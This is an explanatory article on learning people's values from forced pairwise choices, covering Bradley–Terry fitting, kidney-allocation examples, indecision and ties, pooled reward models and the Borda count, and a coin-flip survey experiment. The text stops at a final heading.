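# Learning a person's values from forced choices: ties, indecision and tests on held-out answers

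## How choices are turned into a model of a person's values

Preference elicitation means learning what people value by asking them questions. In one very common version, a researcher shows a person two options, asks which one they would choose, and repeats this some dozens of times with new pairs. These questions are called forced choices because the person must pick one of the options and cannot answer "equal", "I can't decide" or "skip". The researcher then fits a statistical model that reproduces the picks. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have relied on forced choices for decades, and more recently computer scientists have used them to align automated decisions with human values.

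In one such comparison, two patients need the same kidney, and the person is asked who should get it. Patient A is 35 years old, had four alcoholic drinks a week before diagnosis and has no dependents. Patient B is 55, had one drink a week and has two dependents. Suppose the person picks B. The researcher observes only that pick, but wants to know how much weight the person gives each feature, such as how many years' difference in age would outweigh one dependent. One pick isn't enough to work this out, because someone who cares only about dependents would choose B, and so would someone who cares only about drinking.

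More comparisons narrow it down. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave each participant 40 of them, with ages drawn at random from 25 to 70, drinks from one to five and dependents from zero to two. (The paper's main text counts drinks per week and its survey screen counts them per day, which changes the meaning of the weight but not the mathematics.)

### From a patient to a number

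Those ranges allow 690 different patients and more than 237,000 different pairs. Nobody can answer that many questions, so the model has to carry what it learns from a few pairs over to all the others. It can do so because it treats each patient as a short list of numbers, here (age, drinks, dependents), and assumes that the same weights apply to every list. The usual assumption is a linear utility. Utility is the number the model assigns to an option to represent how much the person values it, and "linear" means that each feature adds its own contribution:

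u(patient) = w₁ × age + w₂ × drinks + w₃ × dependents

Suppose the weights are −0.05 per year, −0.4 per drink and +0.7 per dependent. Patient A then has a utility of −3.35 and patient B has −1.75. Only the difference between these totals matters. Being 20 years younger raises A's utility by 1.0 relative to B's, but the three extra drinks lower it by 1.2 and having two fewer dependents lowers it by 1.4, which leaves A 1.6 behind. The weights also show how this imagined person trades one attribute against another. Dividing 0.7 by 0.05 gives 14, so one dependent counts as much as 14 years of age.

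A linear model counts the step from age 30 to 31 exactly as much as the step from 69 to 70, and it counts a drink the same whether or not the patient has children. A researcher who doubts this can add features such as age squared or drinks multiplied by dependents, but must then estimate more weights from the same answers. With very few options, a researcher can instead estimate a separate score for each one. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used only eight patient profiles (young or old, rare or frequent drinker, healthy or with skin cancer in remission), so it could estimate a separate score for each profile as well as a version built from the features.

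### From numbers to answers

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model needs a choice rule, an assumed link from utilities to the probability of each answer. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Equivalently, the log-odds of picking A, meaning the natural logarithm of P(A over B) divided by P(B over A), equal u(A) − u(B). The probability of picking A is 50% when this difference is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. In the example, u(A) is 1.6 lower than u(B), so the model predicts that the person picks A about 17% of the time and B about 83%.

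One derivation of this curve assumes that, at each question, a random disturbance shifts the person's utility for each option, and the person picks whichever option then has the highest utility. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the result is exactly the formula above. McElfresh and colleagues derive their choice probabilities this way. The disturbances cover lapses of attention, passing moods and any consideration the researcher left off the list of features.

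Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the predictions, so utilities have no natural zero. Doubling every weight makes the predicted answers more consistent but leaves the trade-offs unchanged (one dependent still equals 14 years). The ratios between weights therefore describe the person's trade-offs, and the overall size of the weights describes how reliably the person's answers follow them.

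### Fitting the weights

For any candidate set of weights, the choice rule gives a probability to each answer the person actually gave. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set of answers. In practice researchers add up the logarithms instead:

log-likelihood(w) = sum over all comparisons of ln P(the answer given, under weights w)

Each term is the logarithm of a number below one, so the sum is negative, and a sum closer to zero is better. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the weights that bring the sum as close to zero as possible.

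A case with a single weight shows how this works. A person sees ten comparisons in which the patients are alike except that one has one more dependent, and picks that patient eight times. The log-likelihood is 8 × ln P + 2 × ln(1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w)). Some candidate values:

| Weight per dependent | P(pick the patient with one more) | Log-likelihood of the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
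| 0 | 0.50 | −6.93 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −5.13 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −5.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −6.49 |

The best-fitting weight makes the model's expected number of picks equal the actual number, so 10 × P = 8. P is therefore 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, and the weight is ln 4 = 1.39. Ten answers leave this weight uncertain, and the table shows that weights of 1 and 2 fit nearly as well. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.8, which is rough for so few answers but about the right size. If the person had picked the patient with more dependents all ten times, there would be no best weight, because every increase would improve the fit. Researchers deal with this by limiting the range of the weights or penalising large ones.

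With several options, the model usually cannot match every observed frequency. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 respondents per pair. Patient a beats b 63 times, a beats c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a beating c must equal the log-odds of a beating b plus the log-odds of b beating c. That sum is 0.53 + 0.32 = 0.85, but the observed figure is 0.94. The fitted model predicts 64%, 71% and 59%, which are close to the observed frequencies. In general, such a mismatch is the first sign that a single utility per option may be too simple an account of the answers.

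With three weights and a few dozen answers, a computer searches for the weights that best fit the answers. McElfresh and colleagues fitted each person's weights to 20 answers and kept the other 20 for testing. Across participants, the weights were mostly negative for age and alcohol and positive for dependents, as one might expect.

### Where the method comes from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of comparative judgement with normally distributed disturbances. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down what is now called the Bradley–Terry model, which has Gumbel disturbances instead. He also gave a procedure for computing its maximum-likelihood scores, which was historically the main method according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry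 model* (2023) recounts how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952.

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started from axioms about how choice probabilities ought to behave and showed that only one model satisfies them. In that model, the probability of choosing an option from any set is proportional to its strength. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden built the same mathematics into discrete choice analysis, with options described by their features, and economists have used it since to study things like how people choose between car and bus. Using Thurstone's curve rather than Luce's seems to make little difference in applications, according to evidence cited in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017).

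### Where researchers use it to capture values

The largest moral dataset of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of its comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They fitted a linear Thurstone-type model to each voter, combined the models into one, and proposed using the combined model to decide new dilemmas. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports 13 comparisons per respondent, too few to model one person accurately, and uses one model per country instead.

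For kidney allocation, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to choose between patients in all 28 pairs of their eight profiles. In the fitted scores, a healthy young patient who rarely drinks has 1.00 and the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.24, which predicts that about 81% of respondents choose the healthy one. The scores then served as weights to break ties between sets of transplants that save equally many patients. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to this use of the scores because a 90% chance of choosing the young patient over the old one does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. They are right about what the scores mean, and Freedman and colleagues also doubted that the gaps between scores should be taken literally. The gaps made little practical difference in this case, since the simulated matches barely changed when Freedman and colleagues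 replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list further uses, among them the allocation of donated food to food banks and the training of language models. The language-model case is now the most consequential. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to those picks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual training objective, and it is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with the sign reversed. For each comparison, with r the score,

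loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(preferred response) − r(other response))))

The network replaces the linear utility, so researchers don't have to name the features in advance, but they can't read off how much weight each feature gets.

Pooling answers from many people also changes what a probability means. When a researcher fits one person's answers, 80% describes how often that person would pick A. In the survey of 289 people, or in a typical reward model, 80% can mean that four people in five pick A every time. The formula gives the same probability in both cases. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a score free to take any value for each response, the fitted model ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. It is a reasonable way to combine opinions, but the result summarizes a group and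 may not match the values of anyone in it.

### Three things "preference" can mean

Suppose again that the person picked patient B. "They prefer B" might mean that they picked B on this one occasion. It might describe a disposition to pick B most of the time if asked the same question repeatedly. Or it might refer to the value behind the answers, such as the conviction that children should not lose a parent.

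These come apart easily. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, imagine a doctor who puts equity between hospitals ahead of the number of patients treated, and says the opposite the next day although nothing relevant has changed. There are two answers here and no clear disposition. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) brings a similar worry to language models, arguing that annotators sometimes produce a judgement on the spot with no stable view underneath. A firm disposition can also exist without any relevant value: somebody who always clicks the upper patient is perfectly predictable and has revealed nothing about kidneys. (Freedman and colleagues reversed the order of the patients for half of their respondents for this kind of reason.)

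Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a person's answers estimates their disposition to choose one option over another. Calling the fitted utilities the person's values is a further claim that can't be derived from the model's mathematics alone.

Flanigan and Si identify two assumptions on which that claim usually rests. The first is that people always have a decisive preference between two patients, which a forced choice can reveal. The second is that answers to single cases reveal how a person wants decisions made in general. This can fail if, for example, somebody wants kidneys shared fairly between rich and poor districts over a whole year, because the right patient today then depends on who received the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, and prove that within this model Bradley–Terry and its relatives correspond exactly to the special case in which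 the person is never indecisive and no priority makes the right choice in one case depend on what happens in the others.

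## What a forced answer reveals and what it hides

Forced choices directly show only how often people picked each option in each pair they saw. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat these choice probabilities as the preference information in the data. They prove that, with unlimited answers, fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the utilities whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed ones, weighting each pair by how often people saw it. Inferring anything more from the picks, such as how strongly a person prefers one patient over another or whether they had a preference at all, requires assumptions about how the person chose.

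### What no number of picks can settle

Utilities have no natural zero, because adding a constant c to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by the same factor, exp(c), which cancels. So patient B's utility of −1.75 in the running example doesn't mean the person thinks badly of giving B the kidney. Someone who considers both patients excellent candidates and someone who considers both poor ones can give the same answers, because no question lets them give the kidney to neither.

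The constant can differ between groups of options that nobody compares with each other. Annotators for language models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. So a score of 3 for a response about tax and 1 for a response about cooking doesn't mean the first is better. Anything the two options share cancels in the same way. If both patients in every comparison had the same number of dependents, the answers would contain no information about how much dependents matter.

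The size of the weights raises a different problem. The derivation in the previous section added a random disturbance to each utility, and nothing forces that disturbance to have a particular size. If s is its scale, the choice rule becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s))

The predicted answers depend only on the utilities divided by the noise scale s. Weights of −0.05, −0.4 and +0.7 with s = 1 predict the same answers as weights of −0.10, −0.8 and +1.4 with s = 2. The usual formula leaves s out by setting it to 1, a convention that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists among the assumptions needed to derive Bradley–Terry. If one participant's estimated weights are all twice another's, the first may care twice as much or may answer with half as much noise.

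A single pick doesn't show how strong a preference is. Someone who picks B may lean slightly towards it, be deeply convinced, or have chosen it by mistake. Repeating the question many times measures how consistently a person chooses, not how much they care. Somebody who thinks that one drink a week barely matters, but never overlooks it, will pick the lighter drinker every time. Somebody who cares intensely about both age and dependents may split 60 to 40 when the two conflict.

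Forced choices can still reveal trade-offs. Suppose a perfectly consistent person picks the patient with one more dependent when that patient is 10 years older than the other, but picks the younger patient when the gap is 16 years. If their utility is linear, one dependent is worth between 10 and 16 years of age to them, and further comparisons can narrow the range. But the choices can't show whether dependents and age both matter a lot to this person or both matter very little.

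### Three ways to answer without a preference

The discussion so far has assumed that the person leans toward one of the two patients. But a forced choice makes people pick one even when they have no settled preference. Flanigan and Si simulate people who settle such cases at random, with a bias, or by a fixed ranking of the features. Each way of choosing distorts the fitted weights differently.

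The simplest habit is to flip a mental coin. Say that a person is undecided on 30% of the occasions when they see a certain comparison and flips a coin then, and that on the other 70% they pick A nine times out of ten. The researcher observes

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.27, so the fitted difference in utility is about 42% too small. If the person flips a coin equally often in every comparison, the estimated trade-offs are also distorted. Even a patient whom they would otherwise always pick gets only 85% of the picks, so the coin flips shrink large differences more than small ones. A true difference of 1 is estimated as 0.67 and a true difference of 2 as 1.19, so a consideration that is twice as strong as another appears only 1.8 times as strong. Flipping a coin only in close cases creates the opposite distortion, because it shrinks small differences and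 leaves large ones unchanged.

An undecided person may reconsider instead of flipping a coin. In McElfresh and colleagues' model of forced answers, a person first arrives at A, B or "undecided". If undecided, they either pick at random or reconsider until they reach a definite answer. The person above arrives at A 63% of the time, at B 7% and at "undecided" 30%. If they always pick at random when undecided, they choose A 78% of the time. If they always reconsider, they choose A in 63 cases out of 70, which is the original 90%. The same amount of indecision can therefore produce anything from 78% to 90%, depending on how often the person reconsiders, and the final answer doesn't show whether they did.

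Another person breaks every tie for the same minor reason. McElfresh and colleagues describe such a case in their ethics statement. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who has three, yet most preferred to flip a coin when the survey allowed it. The statement gives no percentage, but if 95% chose that patient, for illustration, the fitted weight would be ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 per drink.

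A linear model multiplies that weight by the size of the gap, so it predicts odds of about 130,000 to 1 that the person will choose a patient with one drink over a patient with five. If the other weights stay as they were in the running example, one drink now counts as much as four dependents or 59 years of age, which is more than the survey's 45-year age range. The model treats drinking as the most important thing about a patient, although the person used it only because no other reason was available. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that the forced format may therefore be biased against people who drink more than average.

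More data of the same kind may not expose the error. Suppose this person uses drinks only to break deadlocks and otherwise decides by the number of dependents. They also see comparisons in which one patient has one more dependent and one more drink, and they pick that patient 95% of the time. A model can fit both sets of answers perfectly with weights of 2.94 against each drink and 5.89 for each dependent. But three extra drinks would then outweigh a dependent, so the model predicts that the person would pick a patient with one drink and no dependents over one with four drinks and one dependent 95% of the time. The person would actually pick the second patient. Only comparisons that set a large gap in drinks against a dependent would reveal the error.

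The third habit has nothing to do with the patients. Some people, when undecided, click the option on the left. A researcher can represent this with a bias b:

log-odds of picking the left patient = u(left) − u(right) + b

With b = 2, a person who has no preference picks the left patient 88% of the time. If patient A always appears on the left, the model will represent this habit as a preference for A. Freedman and colleagues took the standard precaution of counterbalancing, which means showing each patient on the left half the time. The person's answers then split 50/50 between the two patients.

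Counterbalancing removes the false preference, but the habit still makes real preferences look weaker, much as coin flips do. Suppose someone with the same bias would pick A 90% of the time without it. They pick A about 99% of the time when A is on the left and 55% when A is on the right. The average is 77%, which gives log-odds of 1.19 instead of 2.20. The researcher can correct this by recording the position and estimating b along with the other weights. Averaging the log-odds for the two positions, 4.20 and 0.20, recovers 2.20 exactly.

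McElfresh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the order of the questions and the available options also change the preferences people express. They gave the same random sequences of comparisons to participants who had to choose and to those who could decline, so question order can't explain a difference between the two groups.

### Why an even split is ambiguous

When researchers pool answers from many people, these habits mix with real disagreement. Suppose that half of all answers favour patient A and half favour B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that three quite different populations fit this result equally well:

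| Population | Picks for A | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random from one occasion to the next | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is undecided and flips a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

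An ordinary forced-choice data set, with one anonymous answer per person, contains only the information in the first two numerical columns, where the three rows are identical. The data therefore fit each of the three populations equally well, and also fit mixtures of them.

A lopsided result narrows the possibilities less than one might expect. Saravanan and colleagues describe each comparison by three quantities. The first, μ, is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. The second, τ, measures how much people differ from one another in a lasting way (it is the variance, across people, of each person's own leaning on a scale from −1 to +1). The third, α, is the share of responses that would favour neither option. Forced answers fix μ, because the share of picks for A equals (1 + μ) / 2, and they restrict the others only through

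α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% of the picks go to A, then μ = 0.4 and as many as 60% of respondents may be undecided. In that case, the other 40% all prefer A, and half of the undecided respondents pick A by coin flip, which adds the remaining 30%.

The remedy follows from the last two columns of the table. Asking the same person to make the same comparison twice isolates lasting disagreement, because the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves equals τ / 2. Letting people decline to answer reveals α. Saravanan and colleagues show that a researcher needs both kinds of question to determine all three quantities. This matters in practice because one population calls for averaging out the noise, another for building separate models for separate groups, and a third for asking people more before deciding anything. In the paper's simulations,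 a rule that used only forced answers chose among these three responses little better than chance. The simulations follow the theory's assumptions exactly, so they illustrate the proof but provide no evidence about how real respondents behave.

The analysis also assumes that undecided people flip a fair coin, which Saravanan and colleagues chose deliberately as the most favourable case. If the tie-break is unfair, even μ can't be recovered. If all respondents are undecided and 95% of them settle on the patient with fewer drinks, the picks split 95 to 5 although nobody prefers either patient. Asking these people twice wouldn't help, because each would give the same answer for the same trivial reason and look like someone with a firm view.

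### Hidden context and the Borda count

Disagreement also affects how a pooled model ranks the options. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the answers but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who is answering, their mood or the instructions they received. They prove the result from the previous section, that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda count. Their proof assumes that each option can have any utility, that presentation order makes no difference and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

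A small example shows why. Patient C is 30 and has no dependents, patient D is 40 and has two, and patient E is 55 and has one. Of 100 respondents, 60 go purely by age and rank them C, D, E. The other 40 go purely by dependents and rank them D, E, C. The researcher doesn't know who follows which principle and fits one utility per patient to all the answers:

| Comparison | Respondents picking the first patient | Fitted model's prediction |
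|---|---|---|
| C against D | 60% | 42% |
| C against E | 60% | 78% |
| D against E | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks D above C, although 60% of respondents pick C over D. This happens because maximum likelihood makes each patient's expected total of picks equal the actual total, just as it matched expected to actual picks in the earlier example with a single weight. C has 60 + 60 = 120 picks, D has 40 + 100 = 140 and E has 40. A patient with a higher utility has a higher expected total against the same field of rivals, so the order of the utilities must match the order of the totals.

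D comes first because all 100 respondents prefer D to E. Without E in the survey, C would have won by 60 to 40. Adding E, a patient nobody would choose over D, has reversed the ranking of C and D. The result therefore depends on which options the researcher includes. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters for language models, whose sampled responses often include many rewordings of the same answer. They add that many developers first reduce the answers for each pair to the majority's choice and then fit the model to those choices. This would put C first, because it ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, a voting rule known as Copeland's.

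Whether D is the wrong answer is debatable. Nobody ranks D last, while 40 people rank C last, so D is a sensible compromise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), however, calls the Borda winner counterintuitive in a similar example with five people and three colours. A stronger criticism is that the analyst has applied a voting rule without choosing one, and that a model which always acts on the highest score gives no weight to the 60 people who prefer C when it chooses between C and D. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when a Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled answers exactly, the top-scoring option is also the one that a majority prefers to every rival. The two can differ only when the fit is imperfect, as it is in the table.

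Pooling people's choices also hides how strongly each person feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility from the extra text, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of the picks go against it, so the model learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from the picks alone, however many there are. The order is correct when the hidden influences on choices are independent for each option and equally variable, as simple lapses of attention might be, but the influence of family income in this example doesn't meet that condition.

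They also tested the idea on real annotations, half from people who judged which response was more helpful and half from people who judged which was less harmful. They measured how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher when the prompt was designed to trick a chatbot. The rate was 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness, 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both without labels to distinguish them. They then fitted a range of possible utilities to each response instead of a single number. The ranges widened when they combined the two kinds of data, which is a warning that some context is missing. Scoring each response by the bottom of its range cut the rate from 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This worked because caution happened to be the right response to that disagreement,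 and a wide range alone doesn't show what people disagree about.

Later papers both use the Borda result and limit it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that reward learning follows majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is compatible with the example above because these are majorities of the recorded labels, which may differ from the majority of the population. An option that wins every one of its single-label comparisons necessarily has the highest total, but the label for C against D would come from a member of the minority 40% of the time.

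*AllotNet* (2026), which models judgements about humanitarian aid, states that the Borda count can put a dominated option first. This is mistaken if "dominated" means that everybody prefers some other option. In the example, everybody prefers D to E, so anyone who prefers E to a third patient must also prefer D to that patient, and E's total can never overtake D's. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this property to show that a pooled model correctly ranks the pairs on which all contexts agree.

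That protection disappears when the utility has to be linear, as it usually is in kidney studies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a pooled linear fit can reverse a preference that every respondent shares. Rawat (2026) simulates an example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Sixty percent of the simulated people value two features equally, and the rest dislike the first feature and ignore the second. One of two nearly identical options has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, in amounts that make both groups prefer it. But when the differences between options are larger, 60% favour the option with more of the first feature, whether or not it also has more of the second. The pooled fit therefore gives nearly all the weight to the first feature and, of the two similar options, ranks the one everyone prefers lower.

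The error became more frequent as the number of answers grew, and with 2,000 answers per pair it appeared in all thirty simulated data sets. The reversed options were almost identical, though, and an alternative rule that forbids such reversals ranked the same option first. The simulation shows that the flaw is real, but not that it would often change an important decision.

Researchers can avoid much of this by modelling the context. McElfresh and colleagues fitted separate weights for each participant. *AllotNet* combines several sets of weights according to observed characteristics of the case, although its validation uses a synthetic population. Separate models don't remove all hidden context, since someone who decides by age on some days and by dependents on others gives answers that pool in the same way as those of the 100 respondents.

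## Why people hesitate, and what forcing an answer changes

People hesitate between two patients for different reasons, and a click on "equal" or "I can't decide" can reflect any of them. McElfresh and colleagues collect several from psychology, philosophy and economics, all of which can arise in the kidney example.

Suppose two patients are 40 and 41, drink the same amount and have the same number of dependents. Someone who won't choose between them is probably indifferent, meaning that they see no difference that matters to them and would be content with either outcome.

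Now suppose one patient is 30 with no dependents and the other is 45 with one child. A person may be in conflict, feeling strongly both that a young patient has more life to lose and that a child needs its parent. Flanigan and Si quote an interviewee who faced a similar choice, between 20 more years of life for a patient with no dependents and 10 more years for a patient with one dependent, and who said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

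A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish between these two cases. With the weights from the running example (−0.05 per year of age and +0.7 per dependent), the one-year gap is worth 0.05. In the harder case, the 15 years are worth 0.75 and the child 0.70, so the difference is again 0.05, and the model predicts that the younger patient gets 51% of the picks both times. Flanigan and Si distinguish the cases by adding up the considerations on each side before comparing them. Indifference means both totals are small, as with 0.05 and 0, and conflict means both are large and close together, as with 0.75 and 0.70.

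A person may also think neither patient should get the kidney. If both patients are nearly 70 and drink heavily, the person may want to offer it to the next patient on the waiting list. McElfresh and colleagues cite consumer research in which shoppers decline to choose between products when they like none of them enough. People can also decline to choose when both options are very good. If both patients are 30 and have two small children, each has such a strong claim that turning either away feels wrong. According to other research that McElfresh and colleagues cite, people often avoid such choices to spare themselves distress. They are not indifferent, because either outcome would upset them.

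Sometimes people hesitate because they need more information. The survey gives a patient's age, drinking and dependents, but not how long the patient has waited or whether the children have another parent. One more fact might produce a firm preference, so such a tie reflects the questionnaire as much as the person's values.

Finally, some people don't want the responsibility. Moral psychologists have found that people often do not want to "play god" and would rather leave the decision to somebody or something else. Such a person may be sure that patient B should get the kidney and still want a doctor or a coin to decide. Another may have a settled view that a lottery is the only fair way to choose between two lives. Both would record ties even though neither is undecided.

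### Why a tie need not mean equality

Philosophers have a well-known objection, the small-improvement argument, to modelling a tie by giving both patients the same utility.

The person is torn between the 30-year-old without dependents (A) and the 45-year-old with a child (B). A third patient, A+, is just like A but has one fewer drink a week, and the person clearly prefers A+ to A. If A and B were exactly equal in value, A+ would be better than B. Yet many people would be just as torn between A+ and B as they were between A and B. It seems to follow that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal. Treating every tie as equal utility also leads to a contradiction, because u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) = u(B) cannot both hold if u(A+) > u(A).

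The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), concludes that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from "better", "worse" and "equal". Others conclude from the same argument that the options can't be compared at all. Chang answers them with an argument by small steps. In kidney terms, suppose a third patient is 70, drinks heavily and is a much weaker candidate than A. B is clearly a stronger candidate than this patient, so the two are comparable. We then improve the third patient by one year or one drink at a time until he matches A. No single step seems large enough to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and B must be comparable too. Arguments of this form need care, because the same reasoning would prove that removing grains one by one never destroys a heap.

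Sceptics about parity reply that the argument assumes too much. The person knows only that A doesn't *clearly* beat B, which is weaker than knowing that A doesn't beat B. Someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins still won't be able to tell after watching one coin go into the first jar, because their uncertainty is much larger than one coin. One jar may still hold more, or the two may be equal. People may be similarly uncertain about their own values.

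John Broome gave another version of the reply in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). On his view, "better than" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and there may be no definite fact about which of A and B is better. Chang answers that hard choices feel different from borderline cases of baldness. If a speaker just decides to count a man with thinning hair as bald, no further question remains, but just deciding that A is the better candidate seems to leave open whether A really is better. Chang fairly describes how many hard choices feel, but that feeling is not strong evidence for a fourth relation.

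The accounts agree that people can remain undecided even when one option gets noticeably better, so a tie doesn't mean the options have exactly equal utility. For fitting a model, this agreement matters more than the dispute. The accounts differ on whether asking more would help. Time and information may resolve uncertainty, but if two patients really are on a par, there is no hidden preference to find.

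A more mundane explanation is that people have a threshold and decline to choose whenever the difference in utility falls below it. This makes a testable prediction. Suppose that a person picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients only when the gap is more than two years. If one threshold explains all their ties, they should be undecided between A and B only while A's age is within two years of the age at which the two patients would be equally good, a range of four years in total. If they stay torn while A's age varies by 15 years, a single threshold can't be the explanation. (McElfresh and colleagues use the phrase "the possibility of parity" for differences too small to support a preference. That is closer to this threshold than to what Chang means.)

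### An experiment with a coin

McElfresh and colleagues ran a small experiment, their Study 1, to test whether researchers can treat ties as random choices. They recruited US participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed everyone the same 15 pairs of patients in the same order. They told participants that the transplant almost always succeeds and that the patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could also choose to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

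McElfresh and colleagues call the patient with more votes in each pair the majority patient. Both groups had the same majority patient in all 15 pairs, so the coin option never changed the winner in this survey, though it did change the margins. The group that had to choose cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for minority patients. The group with the coin option cast 581 and 74, and chose the coin 275 times (30% of its answers).

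| Group and treatment of ties | Majority votes | Minority votes | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Could flip a coin, ties dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Could flip a coin, ties counted as half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Dropping the ties makes the majority look larger than it does in the forced answers, and counting each tie as a half-vote makes it look smaller. McElfresh and colleagues found both differences significant using a chi-squared test (p < 0.01).

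The figures also give a rough estimate of what the coin-flippers would have done if they had had to choose. If the second group had matched the forced share of 83.4%, about 776 of its 930 answers would have been majority votes. It had already cast 581, so the other 195 would have had to come from its 275 ties, or 71% of them. If the undecided had picked at random, 50% of the ties would have gone to the majority patient. If they had reconsidered and then chosen that patient as often as people did in the group's other answers, 88.7% would have. The estimate is about halfway between the two, so a roughly equal mixture of random picks and reconsidered answers would produce it.

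The questions differ widely from this average. On the tenth question, 35 of the 62 people chose the coin, 22 picked the majority patient and 5 picked the other. The forced group split 54 to 6. To match that split, 97% of the coin choices would have to go to the majority patient. On the first question, the figure is only 32%. (The published table gives two coin flips for the first question, but the group's size and the total of 275 both imply 26.) With so few people, figures for single questions are very uncertain, and the 32% could easily be chance. But on the tenth question, fair coins would have given the majority patient only about 64% of the votes, far below the 90% in the forced group, so most of the people who chose the coin there probably leaned toward the majority patient.

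The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values imply, because the test treats every vote as independent even though each person answered 15 questions. Some people side with the majority more consistently than others, so one person's votes are correlated and the true uncertainty is larger. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.1 between a person's answers would raise the p-value for dropped ties above the usual 5% threshold, and a correlation of about 0.2 would do the same for half-votes. The direction of the differences is fairly consistent, though. Dropping ties gives a larger majority than forcing on 13 of the 15 questions, and half-votes give a smaller one on 11.

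Nobody answered the same question both with and without the coin, so the 71% also depends on the groups being alike and on the coin option not affecting people who didn't use it. The second assumption is doubtful, because consumer researchers have reported that offering a no-choice option can change how people weigh the attributes of the other options, even if the no-choice option is unappealing and nobody takes it.

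McElfresh and colleagues conclude from Study 1 that people are not indecisive only when the alternatives are nearly equivalent. The data don't support quite that much. Someone who flips a coin whenever the difference is small, but who still leans slightly towards one patient, would also send more than half of their forced picks to that patient. This is near-indifference with a slight lean, and it fits the overall figure of 71% well. What the experiment does count against is the practice of treating a tie as half a choice for each patient, or as an answer that researchers can drop without consequence. (McElfresh and colleagues test particular reasons for indecision with a larger survey and formal models.)

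Someone who chooses the option "Flip a coin" to allocate a kidney may be endorsing a lottery rather than admitting that they are stuck. In their ethics statement, McElfresh and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that participants considered flipping a coin the fair thing to do. An option worded "I can't decide" might have attracted different people.

### What shoppers do when they can walk away

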